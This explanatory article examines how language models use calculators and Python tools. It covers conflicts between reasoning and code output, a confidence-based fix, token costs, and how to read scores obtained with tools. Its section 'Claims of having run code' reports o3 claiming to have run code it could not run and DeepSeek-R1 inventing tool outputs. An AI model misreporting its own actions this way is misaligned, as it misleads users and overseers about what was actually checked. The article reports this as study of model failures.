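A model can call a tool correctly and still give a wrong answer. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. Its code correctly returned 17, but its own reasoning had reached 18, and it answered 18. That is the squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the x-axis, which are slightly farther from the origin than the closest points.

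The researchers had a language model check more than 32,000 solutions by models trained to mix reasoning with Python. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a conflict between the reasoning and the code's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model solving the problem followed its reasoning. For each of the four models on each of the four datasets, at least 15% of the errors came from ignoring a correct result from the code.

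Always accepting the output would not be safe either, because the code can be wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore estimated how confident the model was when it wrote the code:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where each p is the probability of the likeliest token at that position. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give about 0.62, lower than their ordinary average of 0.70, so one doubtful token has a strong effect. If C was above a threshold, they added an instruction to accept the result, and if not, an instruction to reconsider. This raised the models' average scores by 4.1 to 7.5 points without further training. The gain suggests that many of the ignored results were worth accepting, though the instruction to reconsider may also have helped.

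In tests by Wu and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B correctly multiplied 166 of 1,000 sets of numbers without a calculator, but none when it had to use one. The calculator was exact, so the errors must have come from the calls the model wrote or from how it used the results.

### Claims of having run code

Some models report tool calls that never happened. Transluce, an AI research organisation, found in 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code that it had no means of running. In OpenAI's own tests, o3 made more claims overall than the earlier o1, including more correct and more incorrect ones. In *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 had a tool for looking up functions in a programming library but rarely used it, and occasionally made up an output for a call it had not made.

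Llama-3.3-70B failed in a similar way when Sun, Liu and colleagues told it to consider before acting whether it needed a tool. It wrote that it would call one but never produced a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

These failures are possible because a sentence about running code is ordinary text, which a model can write whether or not any code ran. A real call leaves a record in the software that ran it, and that record is much better evidence than the model's account. A number reported with a false claim could still be right if the model worked it out some other way, but the claim is no reason to trust it.

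### Long reasoning compared with a call

A model without a calculator can often make up for it by reasoning at length, but this is expensive. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* reports tests of Gemini 3 on 44 kinds of basic number task, with its reasoning set to minimal or high:

| Reasoning | Accuracy, shorter numbers | Accuracy, longer numbers | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 92.5% | 63.4% | 293 |
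| High | 86.4% | 85.0% | 6,247 |

High reasoning raised accuracy by almost 22 points on the longer numbers and used 21 times as many tokens. It lowered accuracy on the shorter numbers.

A calculator call avoids most of this token use. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B with a calculator multiplied two to seven numbers of up to four digits with 100% accuracy, in responses limited to 512 tokens. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but for a bare calculation the call clearly uses fewer tokens and is at least as accurate. Kreitner and colleagues' tests also support using a calculator, since models needed thousands of tokens for one hard calculation.

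Running code shortens a model's output less when the hard part is deciding what to calculate. Four of the Python-using models that Xu and colleagues tested still averaged about 1,300 to 2,800 tokens per problem on harder mathematics.

### Reading scores with and without tools

The formula from the first section can be extended to a model that chooses. F is again the share of problems it formulates correctly and E the share of those it evaluates correctly by itself. Let c be the share of correctly formulated problems for which it calls the tool, and u the share of those calls after which the right value reaches the final answer. Leaving out lucky answers, its score is

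F × (c·u + (1 − c)·E)

Without the tool, the score is F·E, so the tool changes the score by F·c·(u − E). If u is lower than E, as it was for Llama 3.2 3B, the tool lowers the score.

Models with different weaknesses can get the same score with tools. A model that formulates 72% of problems correctly, always calls the tool and always copies the result correctly scores 72%. Another model formulates 90% correctly and also copies every result correctly, but it calls the tool for only 60% of these problems and gets half of the rest right without it. It also scores 72%, since 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.72. The first model can improve only by formulating more problems correctly, while the second would gain 18 points by always calling the tool.

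Wu and colleagues tested models on two kinds of problem that separate these effects better. In the multiplication test, the expression is already in the question. In GSM-Hard, the model has to find it. They also worked out what each model would have scored if it could make only a limited number of calls. These are percentages of correct answers:

| Model and test | Calls on at most 20% of problems | At most 40% | At most 80% | Free choice |
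|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, multiplication | 54 | 66 | 90 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSM-Hard | 62 | 62 | 61 | 61 |
| Gemma 3 27B, multiplication | 53 | 65 | 89 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B, GSM-Hard | 58 | 58 | 56 | 56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, multiplication | 13 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM-Hard | 14 | 12 | 4 | 2 |

For Qwen and Gemma, every extra batch of tool calls raised the multiplication score, but none raised the GSM-Hard score. The calls corrected some GSM-Hard answers but changed others from right to wrong.

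Faults in GSM-Hard probably account for part of the ceiling at about 60%, so the scores don't show that these models formulate only about 60% of such problems correctly. Some of the questions make no sense, and most of the answer key came from Codex's own programs. Those programs scored 61.2% in 2022, and it would be a strange coincidence if much newer models had stopped improving at the same point.

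Scores with tools are even harder to interpret when the model can run Python, because a program that solves an equation or tries thousands of cases changes what the model has to formulate. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of a set of maths problems chosen to encourage code use, and GPT-5 on 73.7%. Of the solutions the researchers classed as high-risk, 54.3% relied on code output where they should have given a mathematical argument. Such a solution can end with the right number and raise the score without showing why the number is right.

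### Exact answers to the wrong calculation

The T5 model trained to use a calculator solved only 39.6% of GSM8K. The best of the Qwen models trained by Yue and colleagues failed on 46% of its word problems, even with an exact calculator. These are small models, and some of their errors came from failing to call the calculator or entering numbers incorrectly, but a calculator cannot correct an expression that does not fit the problem. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* recommends using tools wherever numerical errors would be serious, and checking the equation before trusting the result.

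Asking the model again may not help either. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that a remedy should work best when it targets the part of the process that failed. Repeated attempts, like voting, don't correct an error that all the attempts share. If the model keeps failing to convert Weng's minutes to hours, the calculator will return $600 every time.

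Schick and colleagues used GPT-J to insert calculator calls into text. In a passage reporting that 85 patients (23%) were admitted to hospital, GPT-J inserted the call 85 / 23, and the calculator returned 3.70. The division is correct, but the result is meaningless because it divides a number of patients by a percentage.
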